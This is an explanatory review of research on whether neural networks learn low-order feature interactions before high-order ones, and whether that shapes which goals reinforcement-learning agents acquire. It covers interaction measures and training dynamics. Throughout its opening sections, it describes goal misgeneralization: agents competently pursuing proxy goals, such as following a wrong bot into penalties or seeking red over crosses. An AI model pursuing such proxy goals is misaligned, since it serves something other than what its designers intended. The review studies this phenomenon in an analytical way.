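# Do neural networks learn low-order feature interactions first, and does this shape which goals they acquire?

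## The question and the background it needs

A neural network computes its output from many input numbers. A feature interaction is a joint contribution of several inputs to the output that is not the sum of their separate effects, and its order is the number of inputs it involves. Experiments suggest that during training, networks tend to learn interactions among a few inputs before interactions among many. AI safety researchers worry that a system trained by reward will pursue something simpler than what its designers meant. If the tendency to learn low-order interactions first also shapes goals, the order of the interactions behind a goal would help predict whether a system acquires it.

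Designers might train an agent to move through mazes by rewarding it whenever it reaches a cross. In the training mazes, every cross is red, and nothing else is. The agent may learn to pursue crosses or to pursue red things. Both goals take it along the same paths to the same rewards, so the rewards don't distinguish between the two goals. The difference appears only when someone puts the agent in a maze with a blue cross in one corner and a red ring in another.

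Crosses are the intended goal here, and red things are a proxy goal. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) describes a proxy goal as one that encourages much the same behaviour as the intended goal in training but not in new environments. The agent might instead pursue only things that are both red and cross-shaped, in which case neither corner attracts it. If the training mazes never held more than one object, it might also pursue any object.

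### Networks, training and reward

A neural network is a function with adjustable numbers called parameters. The textbook *Mathematical theory of deep learning* (2024) treats a network architecture as a family of functions, one for each setting of the parameters. For a maze agent, the function takes in a picture and outputs a move. In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) trained agents on mazes very similar to the invented ones, sometimes with a red cross as the goal. Each picture is 128 by 128 pixels with three colour values per pixel, so the network receives 49,152 input numbers. The agent can move up, down, left or right.

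Training means finding good parameters. The usual method is gradient descent, which needs a loss, a number that is large when the network does badly. The gradient of the loss gives, for each parameter, how fast the loss would rise if that parameter rose a little. Each training step moves all the parameters a short way in the opposite direction:

new parameters = old parameters − learning rate × gradient of the loss.

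According to *The Principles of Deep Learning Theory* (2021), small variants of this rule account for almost all training in deep learning. Training proceeds in steps, so an experimenter can save the network at any step and examine what it computes by then. "Learned first" means present at an earlier step. The gradient comes from the errors that remain, so once a network does well by one means, the gradient does little to push it towards another that works equally well.

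In reinforcement learning, the agent acts without being told the correct move. A rule written by the designers assigns reward, and training makes the actions that led to reward more likely. Brown and Young's rule gives +1 for reaching the goal object and −0.1 for every other move, so shorter routes receive more reward. The rule refers to the goal object, but the network receives only pictures and rewards, and nothing in either identifies shape as the feature that matters.

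An input is out-of-distribution when training included nothing of its kind, as with the blue cross. Agents can fail on such inputs in different ways. *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) describes an agent that learned to visit coloured spheres in the right order by following an expert bot. When the researchers flipped the agent's view upside down, it got stuck near the edge of the map, which is incompetence. When they replaced the expert with a bot that visited the spheres in a wrong order, the agent still avoided obstacles skilfully, but it followed the bot and repeatedly collected penalties. This is goal misgeneralization, in which the agent stays competent but pursues a proxy goal.

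Shah and colleagues trace goal misgeneralization to the fact that two settings of the parameters can both do well on the training data and still disagree elsewhere. Which one training reaches depends partly on chance, such as the parameters' random starting values, and partly on inductive bias, meaning whatever in the learner itself favours one function that fits the data over another. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) calls this situation "goal-environment ambiguity" and shows that training under it may result in goal misgeneralization. The ambiguity alone doesn't determine which goal the network learns. Predicting that requires an account of the inductive bias, and interaction order is a proposal for part of that account.

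An adversarial perturbation is a small change to an input, chosen deliberately to change the network's output. Anyone can see that the blue cross is a new scene, but a perturbed picture of a red cross may look exactly like the original and still send the agent the wrong way.

### Two small interactions

Two functions of two binary inputs show what an interaction is. AND outputs 1 only when both inputs are 1, and exclusive-or outputs 1 only when exactly one input is 1.

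| First input | Second input | AND | Exclusive-or |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

AND and exclusive-or each output 0 when both inputs are off. Under AND, switching on either input alone changes nothing, and switching on both raises the output by 1, so the whole effect comes from their interaction. Under exclusive-or, switching on either input alone adds 1, so the separate effects predict an output of 2 when both are on. The actual output is 0, so the interaction is −2.

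Another way to count order is by how much one input alone reveals about the output. If both inputs are coin flips, AND outputs 1 a quarter of the time. Learning that the first input is 1 raises that chance to a half, and learning that it is 0 lowers it to zero. The chance that exclusive-or outputs 1 is a half whatever the first input is. This method makes exclusive-or purely a two-input effect and AND partly a one-input effect, which reverses the previous paragraph's conclusion. Published definitions of order differ in this way and others, so "low orders first" can mean several different claims.

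Colour and shape also seem to differ in order when the inputs are pixels. The three colour values of a single pixel show whether it is red, whereas telling a red cross from a red ring requires relating the values of several pixels. If the network instead receives one input for colour and another for shape, each goal involves only one input.

### The argument

The proposed connection between interactions and goals runs as follows:

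1. Networks learn low-order interactions before high-order ones.
2. Proxy goals are lower in order than intended goals.
3. What a network learns first keeps its influence.
4. So interaction order predicts which goal an agent acquires when training does not tell the candidates apart.

If the argument is right, the maze agent will learn to seek redness first, keep seeking it, and go to the red ring. Similar experiments have had mixed results. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained an agent to reach a yellow line and then let it choose between a yellow gem and a red line. It usually chose the gem, which fits the argument. Brown and Young, however, found that shape tended to guide their agents more than colour did, and that the cross shape had more influence than any other feature.

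Premise 1 has direct experimental support. *Towards the Dynamics of a DNN Learning Symbolic Interactions* (2024) describes an early phase of training in which medium- and high-order interactions shrink towards zero while the network comes to encode mainly low-order ones. The shrinking interactions are noise from the random starting parameters, so the premise should be read as a claim about what training builds, not about which interactions are present at the start. The premise also needs a stated definition of order. *The Interaction Bottleneck of Deep Neural Networks* (2025) measures the interaction of two inputs while a varying number of others stay visible, takes that number as the order, and reports that networks emphasise low and high orders and neglect the middle. This finding concerns how strong the interactions are rather than when they are learned, but it is a reason not to assume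 that networks progress steadily from simple to complex interactions under every definition.

Premise 2 restates an older conjecture. Langosco and colleagues expected learned proxies to be easier to learn than the intended objective, either because they use simpler features or because they are "denser", meaning that they give the learner feedback more often. Their example is human evolution, which selected for leaving descendants but produced creatures that care about food and love. *Reinforcement Learning Goal Misgeneralization*, an online post, likewise suggests that agents generally learn the simpler of several goals. Neither source mentions interaction order. Simpler goals may well be lower in order in some cases, but density has nothing to do with order, and a goal can be easy to learn just because it is dense.

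Premise 2 is also as much about designers as about networks. Suppose the designers had wanted red things and, by accident, had put only red crosses in the mazes. The training data would be the same and the agent would learn the same thing, but the proxy would now be the shape. Premises 1 and 3 could still support the prediction that the agent learns the lower-order goal, but premise 2 is needed to conclude that this is a bad outcome.

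The fullest statement of premise 3 is an online essay, *Path dependence in ML inductive biases*, which is about how much a finished network depends on the path training took. If it depends heavily, circuits (parts of the network that each do one job) that are learned early are never deleted. They can "screen off" later ones, because training creates no pressure to build a second circuit for a job that is already done. In the maze, an agent that already reaches every cross by its colour makes almost no errors that could teach it about shape. If the dependence is weak, later circuits routinely destroy and replace earlier ones, and the order of learning doesn't affect the final network. The essay is mostly agnostic about which is true.

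Evidence is mixed on whether early goals last. Brown and Young trained some agents on one goal object and then on another, and the values attached to the first object's features persisted through the second stage. Shah and colleagues report an agent that lost its early habit. It was rewarded for chopping trees, which grew back faster when more were standing. It first learned to chop every tree it found, which caused near-total deforestation and a long period of almost no reward. It eventually learned to chop only when at least seven trees remained. But the early habit had begun to reduce the agent's reward, whereas pursuing red does not reduce reward in the training mazes. The tree case therefore shows that an early goal can give way under correction, but not that it would do so without correction.

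The argument often appears alongside the claim that high-order interactions are the fragile ones that adversarial perturbations break, though none of its premises depend on this. The claim has some intuitive appeal, since an effect that requires ten inputs to have particular values can fail if any one of them changes. *Towards the Dynamics of a DNN Learning Symbolic Interactions* cites a proof that high-order interactions are less stable under random noise in the inputs or parameters, but that result does not automatically extend to adversarial perturbations. Fragility is also different from failure to generalize, which Zhang, Ren and Lou (2026) measure in *Mathematical Principles and Experimental Discoveries of the Emergence of Symbolic Patterns*. They found that over 70% of the first-order interaction effect in a trained network also appeared in a comparison network trained on the test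 data, against about 33% at the sixth order. If the fragility claim is right, it bears on how reliably an agent would stick to a high-order goal once it had one, rather than on which goal it acquires.

### Learned first and preferred at the end

Neural networks' tendency to learn simple functions is usually called "simplicity bias". The term covers at least two claims that the argument must keep separate. The first is that networks learn the simple parts of a function earlier in training. The second is that training ends at a simple function among those that fit the data. Either could be true without the other. If colour is a simpler feature than shape, for example, a network might learn colour first but rely on shape by the end of training, or learn both at the same step and end up relying on colour.

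In *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more*, Lampinen, Chan and Hermann (2024) show that a network can learn one feature well before another without favoring it in its final answers. They gave a network 32 on-off inputs and trained it to report two things through separate outputs: the value of one input, and whether the sum of four others was odd, which is exclusive-or extended to four inputs. The network learned the one-input task almost at once and the four-input task much later, but it ended with perfect accuracy on both. The easy feature still accounted for far more of the variation in the network's internal activity, which is a preference of a sort. Training the hard feature first narrowed that difference without removing it, so timing explains part of the effect and something else about complexity explains the rest. The experiment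 doesn't show which feature the network would have used if either had been enough to produce a single output, as in the maze agent's case.

Researchers move freely between the two claims. *Early learning of the optimal constant solution in neural networks and humans* (2024) describes "dynamical" simplicity biases that help networks generalize by preserving early knowledge through later training, which combines a claim about timing with premise 3. *SimBa* (2024), a paper on reinforcement learning, defines the bias by the function a network converges to but estimates it from untrained networks, because the two are reported to correlate. *A Modern Look at Simplicity Bias in Image Classification Tasks* (2025) describes a preference for simple functions that is present even before training. A preference among untrained networks may be good evidence about where training ends, but it is not an observation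 of what networks learn first.

"Early" can also mean either few training steps or few examples. Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, model a learner that picks whichever function gives the shortest total description of the data. The total is the length of the function plus the number of examples times the extra length each example needs because the function predicts imperfectly. With few examples, a short, crude function gives the shortest total. With many, a longer and more accurate function does, because the reductions per example add up to more than the function's added length. This calculation doesn't involve training steps. In the mazes, colour and shape predict reward equally well, so the extra length per example is the same for both, and the learner will never pick the longer function however many red crosses it sees. A few blue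 crosses would make the extra length per example differ between colour and shape.

Claims about what networks learn first also differ. Biderman, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Just "Fix it in Post"*, review work in which networks learn the average differences between classes before more complex statistics, and other work in which they learn slowly varying functions before rapidly varying ones. They note that neither result is a straightforward generalization of the other. They also raise the possibility that networks learn frequent patterns first, and that frequent patterns happen to be simple. In that case, low order would correlate with early learning but not cause it, and a rare low-order pattern would have no head start.

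Evidence about timing can show at most that the maze agent learns redness first. Nothing in the reward will then remove it, but the essay on path dependence lists another way early circuits might disappear. In a late, abrupt reorganization akin to "grokking", a network that has long fitted its training data switches to a different way of computing the same answers. If this happened after the agent had settled on red, a record of its early training would suggest a different goal from the one suggested by its behaviour in the maze with the blue cross.

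## What the order of an interaction is

Research on what networks learn uses four definitions of order, which often assign different orders to the same function, as the two ways of counting did for AND and exclusive-or. The differences show up in the majority function of three inputs, which outputs whichever value at least two of the inputs have.

### Fourier degree

Suppose every input is either +1 or −1. Any function of such inputs equals a sum of terms, each of which is a coefficient times a product of some of the inputs. The Fourier degree of a term is the number of inputs multiplied together in it. Abbe, Bengio and colleagues (2024), in *Generalization on the Unseen, Logic Reasoning and Degree Curriculum*, give the expansion of majority:

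Maj(x₁, x₂, x₃) = ½(x₁ + x₂ + x₃ − x₁x₂x₃).

The coefficient of a product is the average, over all eight possible inputs, of the function's output times that product. Majority agrees with x₁ on six of the eight inputs and disagrees on two, so the coefficient of x₁ is (6 − 2)/8 = ½. It agrees with x₁x₂x₃ only when all three variables are equal, which happens twice, so that coefficient is (2 − 6)/8 = −½. Majority agrees with the product of any two variables on four inputs and disagrees on four, so the coefficient of each pair is zero.

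A term's weight is the square of its coefficient. Majority's four terms each have weight ¼, so three quarters of the weight is at degree 1 and one quarter at degree 3. Abbe and colleagues call the list of total weights at each degree, from highest to lowest, the degree profile. For majority it is (¼, 0, ¾, 0). The degree of the whole function is the highest degree present, here 3, which doesn't show how much of majority is simple. The degree-1 part alone, ½(x₁ + x₂ + x₃), has the right sign for every vote. The degree-3 term only makes the output the same size for close and unanimous votes.

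### Harsanyi interactions

Fourier degree averages over every possible input. This works better for tasks on strings of bits than for images, because almost every combination of pixel values looks like noise. Researchers who study image and language models often take one input at a time instead and "mask" parts of it, replacing them with a baseline value meant to carry no information.

Let v(T) be the network's output when only the parts in the set T are visible. Ren, Gao and colleagues (2023), in *Where We Have Arrived in Proving the Emergence of Sparse Interaction Primitives*, define the Harsanyi interaction of a set S as

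I(S) = sum over all subsets T of S of (−1)^(|S| − |T|) × [v(T) − v(∅)],

where |S| is the number of parts in S and ∅ is the empty set. The order of the interaction is |S|. For a pair, the formula reduces to the output with both parts visible, minus the outputs with each one visible, plus the output with neither. That is the calculation that gave +1 for AND and −2 for exclusive-or.

For majority, let all three inputs be 1 and let a hidden input count as 0. One visible input isn't enough to change the output, so each input alone has an interaction of 0. Any two visible inputs raise the output to 1, so each pair has an interaction of +1. The three pairs add up to 3, but the output with everything visible is only 1, so the triple has an interaction of −2. Majority therefore has no Harsanyi interaction of order 1, even though most of its Fourier weight is at degree 1.

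The interactions also depend on the particular input. If the third vote is 0, hiding it makes no difference, and only the +1 for the first two remains. Kang, Erginbas and colleagues (2024) give an example from language in *Learning to Understand*, where they call the same quantity the Möbius transform. They gave the review "Her acting never fails to impress" to a version of the language model BERT trained to rate sentiment. "Never" and "fails" each had a strong negative effect alone and a strong positive effect together. All the effects added up to a rating of +0.98. Masking "never" removed every interaction that involved it and lowered the rating to −0.96.

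For any masked input, the interaction effects of all fully visible sets add up to the network's output. Ren, Gao and colleagues call this universal matching. It follows from algebra and would hold even for a table of random numbers, because the formula turns 2ⁿ outputs into 2ⁿ effects without losing information. We therefore learn something about a network from a good match only if a small share of the effects is enough to produce it.

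Harsanyi interactions describe an OR badly. If any one of ten blue patches is enough to make a network recognise the sky, the formula needs 1,023 interactions to express it, one for every non-empty set of patches. Li and Zhang (2023), in *Defining and Quantifying AND-OR Interactions for Faithful and Concise Explanation of DNNs*, therefore add a second type. A Harsanyi interaction is an AND, which contributes only when every part in S is visible. An OR interaction contributes when at least one is, as "boring" or "disappointing" might each be enough to make a film review negative. Its effect is

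I_or(S) = −(sum over all subsets L of S of (−1)^(|S| − |L|) × v(N without L)),

where N is the set of all parts. This is the AND formula with visible and hidden parts exchanged and the sign reversed.

Li and Zhang split a network's output between the two types so that the absolute values of all the effects have the smallest possible sum. Majority has no unique best split. The effects in the AND version above sum to 1 + 1 + 1 + 2 = 5 in absolute value. Another version gives +1 to each input alone, −1 to the AND of all three and −1 to the OR of all three. It also reproduces majority exactly with a sum of 5, and no split has a smaller sum. Order 1 therefore has none of the total strength in the first version and three fifths of it in the second, and the method gives no basis for choosing between them.

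### Context order

Much of the work on adversarial perturbations uses a measure that always concerns pairs. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Game-Theoretic Interactions of Different Orders*, take two inputs i and j, make m other inputs visible as context, and ask how much i and j do together beyond what each does alone:

I⁽ᵐ⁾(i, j) = average over all sets S of m other inputs of [v(S+i+j) − v(S+i) − v(S+j) + v(S)].

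m is the context order of a "multi-order interaction", the papers' term for this quantity. If i and j are the two eyes in a picture of a face, their interaction is measured with little else visible when m is low and with most of the face visible when m is high.

With no context, the interaction between the first two voters in the majority example is 1 − 0 − 0 + 0 = +1. With the third vote visible, it is 1 − 1 − 1 + 0 = −1, because one more vote is then enough for a majority and a second adds nothing. The mean of the two numbers is the Shapley interaction index, an older measure from game theory. Here it is zero, so by this measure the two voters don't interact.

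These numbers are sums of Harsanyi interactions. The output v(S+i+j) is the sum of all interactions within S+i+j, plus a constant. Subtracting v(S+i) removes the interactions that lack j, and subtracting v(S+j) removes those that lack i. Interactions that lack both have then been subtracted twice, so v(S) is added back once. This leaves every interaction made up of i, j and any subset of S. For majority, these sum to +1 when S is empty, from the pair alone, and to +1 − 2 = −1 when S contains the third voter, because the three-way interaction is −2.

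Averaging over S gives each interaction a weight. If there are n inputs in total and a set T contains t of the others, then T lies inside a random context of m inputs with probability C(m, t)/C(n−2, t), where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a. Hence

I⁽ᵐ⁾(i, j) = sum over all sets T of other inputs of [C(m, t)/C(n−2, t)] × I(T+i+j).

Suppose a network's output contains a single interaction, between i and j. Then T is empty, t is 0, and the weight is 1 for every m. The pair's measured strength is the same at every context order, though no other input affects it. Strength at a high context order is therefore no evidence that the network learned patterns among many inputs. Patterns of moderate size also get the most weight at high context orders. With twelve inputs, a pattern of four that includes i and j has weight 1/45 at m = 2, 2/9 at m = 5 and 1 at m = 10. Low context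 orders are easier to interpret, because at m = 0 the measure is the Harsanyi interaction of the pair.

Interactions of opposite sign can cancel in the middle of the range. Suppose a pair has an interaction of +1, and all the three-input interactions that contain it add up to −2. The formula then gives 1 − 2m/(n−2), which starts at +1, reaches zero halfway and ends at −1, so its absolute value is large at both ends and small in the middle. *The Interaction Bottleneck of Deep Neural Networks* reports this shape for real networks. Since a function with no interaction above order 3 can also produce it, the shape alone doesn't establish that real networks contain larger patterns, though they may well.

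Zhang, Chen and colleagues acknowledged that their measure "reflects a mixture" of interactions of different orders, and they proposed a purified version that averages I(T+i+j) over sets T of exactly m inputs. For the majority function, this version gives +1 and −2, matching the Harsanyi calculation. Most later studies kept the mixed version, including *A Unified Game-Theoretic Interpretation of Adversarial Robustness* (Ren, Zhang and colleagues, 2021).

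Ren, Zhang and colleagues also prove that the network's output is a weighted sum of these pairwise quantities, plus the effects of single inputs. Each ordered pair has weight (n−1−m)/(n(n−1)), which falls as m rises. For majority, the weights are 1/3 at m = 0 and 1/6 at m = 1, so the six ordered pairs contribute 6 × (1/3 − 1/6) = 1, the correct output. One unit of strength at m = 0 affects the output n−1 times as much as one unit at the highest m, so a graph of I⁽ᵐ⁾ makes high context orders look more important to the output than they are.

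### Many-body interactions in data

The three measures so far describe a function. Data also has interactions, in the sense that some words or pixels make others more likely. Rende, Gerace and colleagues (2024), in *A distributional simplicity bias in the learning dynamics of transformers*, borrow the physicists' term "many-body interaction" for these. A distribution over sequences of tokens (words or pieces of words) has only two-body interactions if it takes the form

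p(s) = (1/Z) × exp(−sum over i and j of J_ij × U(s_i, s_j)).

J_ij is the strength of the connection between positions i and j, U depends on which two tokens occupy them, and Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. In a four-body distribution, each term in the sum depends on four tokens together.

To put majority in this form, imagine a data set with three random votes and a label y, each +1 or −1, in which the label usually equals the majority. Its probabilities are proportional to

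exp(b × y × Maj) = exp[(b/2)(yx₁ + yx₂ + yx₃ − yx₁x₂x₃)],

where a larger b means a more reliable label. The label has a two-body interaction with each vote and a four-body interaction with all three. Each Fourier degree has gone up by one because the label now counts as a member of the interaction. A model restricted to two-body interactions can still predict the likelier label for every vote, although it will be too confident about unanimous votes relative to close ones.

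Rende and colleagues study such interactions in real text by making "clones" of a text collection, which are artificial data sets that keep interactions only up to a chosen order. They train a simplified transformer whose attention weights depend on the tokens' positions but not their identities, then generate text from it. Between layers, the model squares its intermediate values, which multiplies contributions from different tokens. The number of layers therefore sets the highest order the model can capture, which is 2 for one layer, 3 for two layers and 5 for three. The interactions in the clones are properties of the text. A trained network may have learned only some of them, and it may also have Harsanyi interactions that match nothing in the text.

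### How the answer depends on the set-up

Even under a single definition, order depends on what counts as an input. Exclusive-or is the standard example of a function that needs two inputs at once. Suppose someone replaces the second input with a new one that is 1 exactly when the two original inputs differ. This loses no information, because the old second input can be recovered from the first input and the new one. Exclusive-or now has order 1, because it equals the new input, while the old second input has order 2, because it is the exclusive-or of the first input and the new one. In general, changes of this kind move the Fourier coefficients to other sets of inputs (Kang, Butler and colleagues, 2025, *SPEX*). Order may also be different for the later layers of a network, because their inputs are features computed by earlier layers.

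The choice of baseline matters as much. For a function β₁x₁ + β₂x₂ + β₁₂x₁x₂ and a baseline (b₁, b₂), Fumagalli, Muschalik and colleagues (2024), in *Unifying Feature-Based Explanations with Functional ANOVA and Cooperative Game Theory*, give these effects:

- x₁ alone: (β₁ + β₁₂b₂)(x₁ − b₁)
- x₁ and x₂ together: β₁₂(x₁ − b₁)(x₂ − b₂)

The baseline of one input appears in the separate effect of the other. Moving it shifts strength from order 2 to order 1 or back. AND is x₁x₂ and exclusive-or is x₁ + x₂ − 2x₁x₂, so when both inputs are 1 the formulas give:

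| Function | Baseline | Each input alone | The pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| AND | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| AND | ½ | ¼ | ¼ |
| Exclusive-or | 0 | 1 | −2 |
| Exclusive-or | ½ | 0 | −½ |

With a baseline of 0, AND has only a joint effect, while exclusive-or also has separate effects. With a baseline of ½, the average value of a coin flip, this reverses and the results agree with the Fourier expansion. Majority also agrees with the Fourier expansion at this baseline, with effects of +¼ for each input, zero for each pair and −¼ for the triple. Much of the disagreement between the Fourier and Harsanyi definitions therefore comes from different meanings of "absent". The agreement at ½ requires the function to follow its formula between 0 and 1, which a network never trained on inputs of ½ may not do.

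Experiments differ in how they mask variables. *The Interaction Bottleneck of Deep Neural Networks* and Ren, Zhang and colleagues use average values. Zhang, Ren and Lou replace a word's embedding (the list of numbers that represents it) with a fixed one, overwrite blocks of an early layer in image networks, and move the points of three-dimensional objects to the centre. Ren, Gao and colleagues mention earlier work that chose baselines by how few strong interactions they produced. If an experiment used such baselines and found few strong interactions, that result would be partly due to how the baselines were chosen.

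Researchers also decide how finely to divide the input. Calculating every Harsanyi interaction among n inputs takes 2ⁿ runs of the network. That is 1,024 runs for ten inputs, but it is impractical for the 49,152 numbers in a maze picture. Most studies therefore work with about ten patches or words, and grouping changes the order. If the first two voters in the majority example become one unit, that unit decides the vote by itself. Its effect is +1, the third voter has no effect, and the interaction between them is 1 + 1 − 2 = 0, so majority is now a function of order 1. Likewise, a single patch that holds the whole object may be enough to tell a cross from a ring.

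Zhang, Ren and Lou divide an early layer of an image network into 25 blocks, select the ten with the strongest activity and keep the other fifteen visible throughout. An interaction between one selected block and five of the fifteen counts as order 1, because those five are never hidden. So the orders they report for images are lower limits on the number of blocks involved.

Finally, the interactions found depend on which output number is analysed. A network could add up three votes and output 1 if the total exceeds 1.5. The total has only order-1 interactions, while the thresholded output has the pairs and the triple found earlier. Published studies also analyse different outputs. *The Interaction Bottleneck of Deep Neural Networks* uses the log odds of the correct class, log(p/(1−p)), whereas Ren, Zhang and colleagues use log p. Inputs that contribute independently to the log odds appear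 to interact in log p, because log p levels off as p approaches 1.

### What order does not measure

Order is different from other kinds of complexity, such as spatial frequency, which is how rapidly brightness changes across a picture. A detector for a fine checkerboard can add up the pixels with alternating signs, so it has order 1 even though it responds to the highest frequency. A detector that multiplies the brightness of the left half of a picture by that of the right half responds only to slow changes, but it consists mostly of interactions between pixels. Ren, Zhang and colleagues therefore treat frequency as a competing explanation of adversarial perturbations and test it separately.

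A function's order does not determine how long its description is. "Output 1 if an odd number of the thousand inputs are 1" is a short description of a function with Fourier degree 1,000. A weighted sum of a thousand inputs has order 1, but if the weights are arbitrary, its description must list all of them. A learner biased toward short descriptions, like the one Marty and colleagues model, could therefore favor the high-order function.

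Many networks are piecewise linear, meaning that their output is made up of flat pieces, and some researchers measure complexity by counting the pieces. This count does not determine the order of the interactions. A zigzag function of one input can have thousands of pieces and still be order 1. The function max(0, x₁ + … + x₁₀₀ − 99) has only two pieces, but when every input is 0 or 1 it is the AND of all 100 inputs, which is a single Harsanyi interaction of order 100.

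An interaction's order is the number of different variables in it, whatever their powers, so it can differ from polynomial degree. *Understanding and Unifying Fourteen Attribution Methods with Taylor Interactions* (2023) proves that the Harsanyi interaction of S is the sum of all terms in the function's Taylor series (its expansion in powers of the inputs) that involve exactly the variables in S. With a baseline of 0, x₁⁵ has degree 5 but order 1, and x₁x₂³ has degree 4 but order 2.

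### How few interactions are enough

The main empirical claim about AND-OR interactions is that they are sparse, meaning that a small number account for nearly everything a network does with an input. Zhang, Ren and Lou tested image classifiers, a network for three-dimensional objects and language models with up to 14 billion parameters. Ten input variables allow 2,048 possible interactions, but the average number that were non-negligible ranged from 10.2 to 79.1 across models and did not change much with model size. The 100 strongest interactions reproduced the outputs on all masked versions of an input with an R² of 0.997, where 1 is a perfect match. Some sparsity is expected because the procedure searches for a sparse description, as its developers acknowledge. But if the outputs were unrelated to one another, the search would not find 100 interactions that reproduced more than a thousand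 of them this well.

Ren, Gao and colleagues prove that interactions are sparse if three conditions hold: there are no interactions above some order M, the average output rises as more of the input becomes visible, and hiding parts of the input doesn't lower the average output too steeply. In three language models, 85% to 90% of inputs met the second condition, and interactions were fairly sparse on the rest too. The models had about 29 to 51 strong interactions per input, compared with theoretical limits of roughly 180 to 290 and 1,024 possible interactions. *Two-Phase Dynamics of Interactions Explains the Starting Point of a DNN Learning* (2024) puts the number of strong interactions at around n^κ/τ, where n is the number of input variables, τ is the threshold for a strong effect and κ is between 0.9 and 1.2, so the number would grow roughly in proportion to n. The proof isn't evidence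 that networks prefer low-order interactions, because it assumes there are no very high-order ones. In the experiments with ten input variables, however, M was 9, so this assumption excluded only the interaction of all ten.

The same work lists functions that break the rule. The exclusive-or of ten inputs is one Fourier term of degree 10, but with a baseline of 0 it has 1,023 Harsanyi interactions, from +1 for each input alone to −512 for all ten. Random noise in the output also spoils sparsity. An interaction of order k combines 2ᵏ outputs, so if each has independent noise, the variance of the result is 2ᵏ times that of a single output. At order 10, the typical error is 32 times as large. In a comparison across orders, high-order interactions can therefore look strong just because the measurement is noisy.

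Kang, Erginbas and colleagues provide support from outside the group that developed the AND-OR method. They calculated all the Möbius coefficients for two BERT models and a medical classifier based on decision trees, each with about 20 inputs. A few thousand of the roughly one million coefficients were enough to reproduce the outputs almost perfectly, and most of those were of low order. But their algorithm for finding such coefficients in larger inputs failed in practice because the Möbius transform amplifies noise. In *SPEX*, Kang, Butler and colleagues switched to a Fourier transform, which averages the noise out. Their transform covers the ways of masking a single input, whereas the expansion that Abbe and colleagues use covers all inputs. Most of the terms that *SPEX* found involved fewer than five parts of the input, even in texts of about a thousand words. *ProxySPEX* (2025) cites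 other theoretical and experimental work in which transformers have sparse or low-degree Fourier expansions.

Other criticism concerns what the interactions mean. Fumagalli and colleagues call them difficult to interpret because a function of d inputs has 2ᵈ of them. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (2026), which is about explanation methods in general, argues that "faithfulness" is an incompletely specified relation between a model and its explanation, so researchers can define it in competing ways. Work on Harsanyi interactions defines it as matching the outputs on masked inputs. *Towards the Dynamics of a DNN Learning Symbolic Interactions* itself warns that a simplified stand-in for a network can closely match its outputs without using the same patterns of inference. The tie between different descriptions of majority is a small example of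 this.

One way to test whether interactions are meaningful is to check whether the same ones recur. *Does a Neural Network Really Encode Symbolic Concepts?* (2023) acknowledges that no theory guarantees that a strong interaction represents a meaningful concept, and examines the question by experiment. In a later test, Zhang, Ren and Lou divided pictures of faces into nine parts and collected the 100 interactions that were most often strong. These covered 83.0% of the strong interactions in an average picture, compared with 68.7% for three-dimensional motorbikes. Nine parts allow about a thousand possible interactions, so this is far more overlap than chance would produce. It shows that the interactions capture something regular about the network's behaviour, though perhaps not how the network computes its answer. Zhang, Ren and Lou describe their method as projecting a network's patterns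 of inference onto the space of interactions. They say that other representations are possible, and do not consider the result fully equivalent to the function the network computes.

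## Measurements of which orders networks learn first

To see what a network learns first, researchers save copies of it, called checkpoints, during training and compute the interactions in each one. They usually measure training time in epochs, or full passes through the training data. Much of this work comes from Quanshi Zhang's group at Shanghai Jiao Tong University, which mostly uses the AND-OR version of Harsanyi interactions.

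### Two phases of training

The group's main finding is that networks learn interactions in two phases. Before training, most of the interaction strength is at medium orders. In the first phase, medium- and high-order interactions fade and low-order ones grow, until the network has little besides low-order interactions. In the second phase, the network gradually learns interactions of higher and higher order. *Two-Phase Dynamics of Interactions Explains the Starting Point of a DNN Learning* first described this pattern in image classifiers, two small BERT models that rate film reviews, and a network that recognises three-dimensional objects.

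The starting pattern reflects how many sets there are of each size. Ten parts of an image form 10 sets of one, 252 sets of five and one set of ten. An untrained network responds to masking more or less at random. If every set has a random effect of about the same size, the sets of five have the largest total because there are the most of them. If the outputs are random instead, the typical effect grows with order, but the peak only moves from five to six. These counts also make the end of the first phase more impressive, because a few dozen small sets then have a larger total effect than hundreds of larger ones.

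It is less clear whether training removes the medium-order interactions, as the papers say it does in the first phase. *Towards the Dynamics of a DNN Learning Symbolic Interactions* counts only "salient" interactions, which are those at least 3% as large as the average difference between the network's output for a full input and its output for a completely masked one. That difference is small in an untrained network and grows during training, so an interaction can drop out of the count even if training never changes it. For example, a random interaction with a strength of 0.01 counts when the average difference is 0.1, because the threshold is 0.003, but not when the difference reaches 5 and the threshold is 0.15. By then the interaction is too small to affect the network's answers, so the network does rely on low orders. But the first phase may consist largely of low-order interactions growing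 larger than the random ones.

The group links the second phase to overfitting, in which a network improves on its training data in ways that don't carry over to new data. The usual sign of overfitting is a widening gap between test loss and training loss, and in these networks the gap widens at about the time higher orders appear. This match is partly by definition, because the first report set the boundary between the phases at the epoch when the gap began to widen. But it also found that most networks had only the lowest orders just before that epoch. Test accuracy kept rising in the second phase, so some of what the networks learned then was useful.

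One experiment suggests that some of the late interactions come from fitting mislabelled images. The researchers mislabelled 0.17% of the training images in two standard datasets, one of handwritten digits and one of small photographs. The trained networks classified the mislabelled images with interactions of much higher order than they used for the others. This makes sense because a 3 labelled 7 has the same simple features as the correctly labelled 3s, so a network can fit the wrong label only by using some combination of parts peculiar to that picture.

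Zhang, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Randomness of Low-Layer Parameters Determines Confusing Samples in Terms of Interaction Representations*, found that the late growth in high-order interactions occurs on only some images, even when the labels have not been altered. Most of these high-order interactions had opposite signs and largely cancelled. On the other images, the network kept using low-order interactions. Images with a high loss were more likely to be affected, but the high-loss images and the affected images were not the same set. Which images were affected depended mainly on the random values of the parameters in the network's lower layers. Two networks with the same architecture, the same training data and similar accuracy could have completely different sets of affected images.

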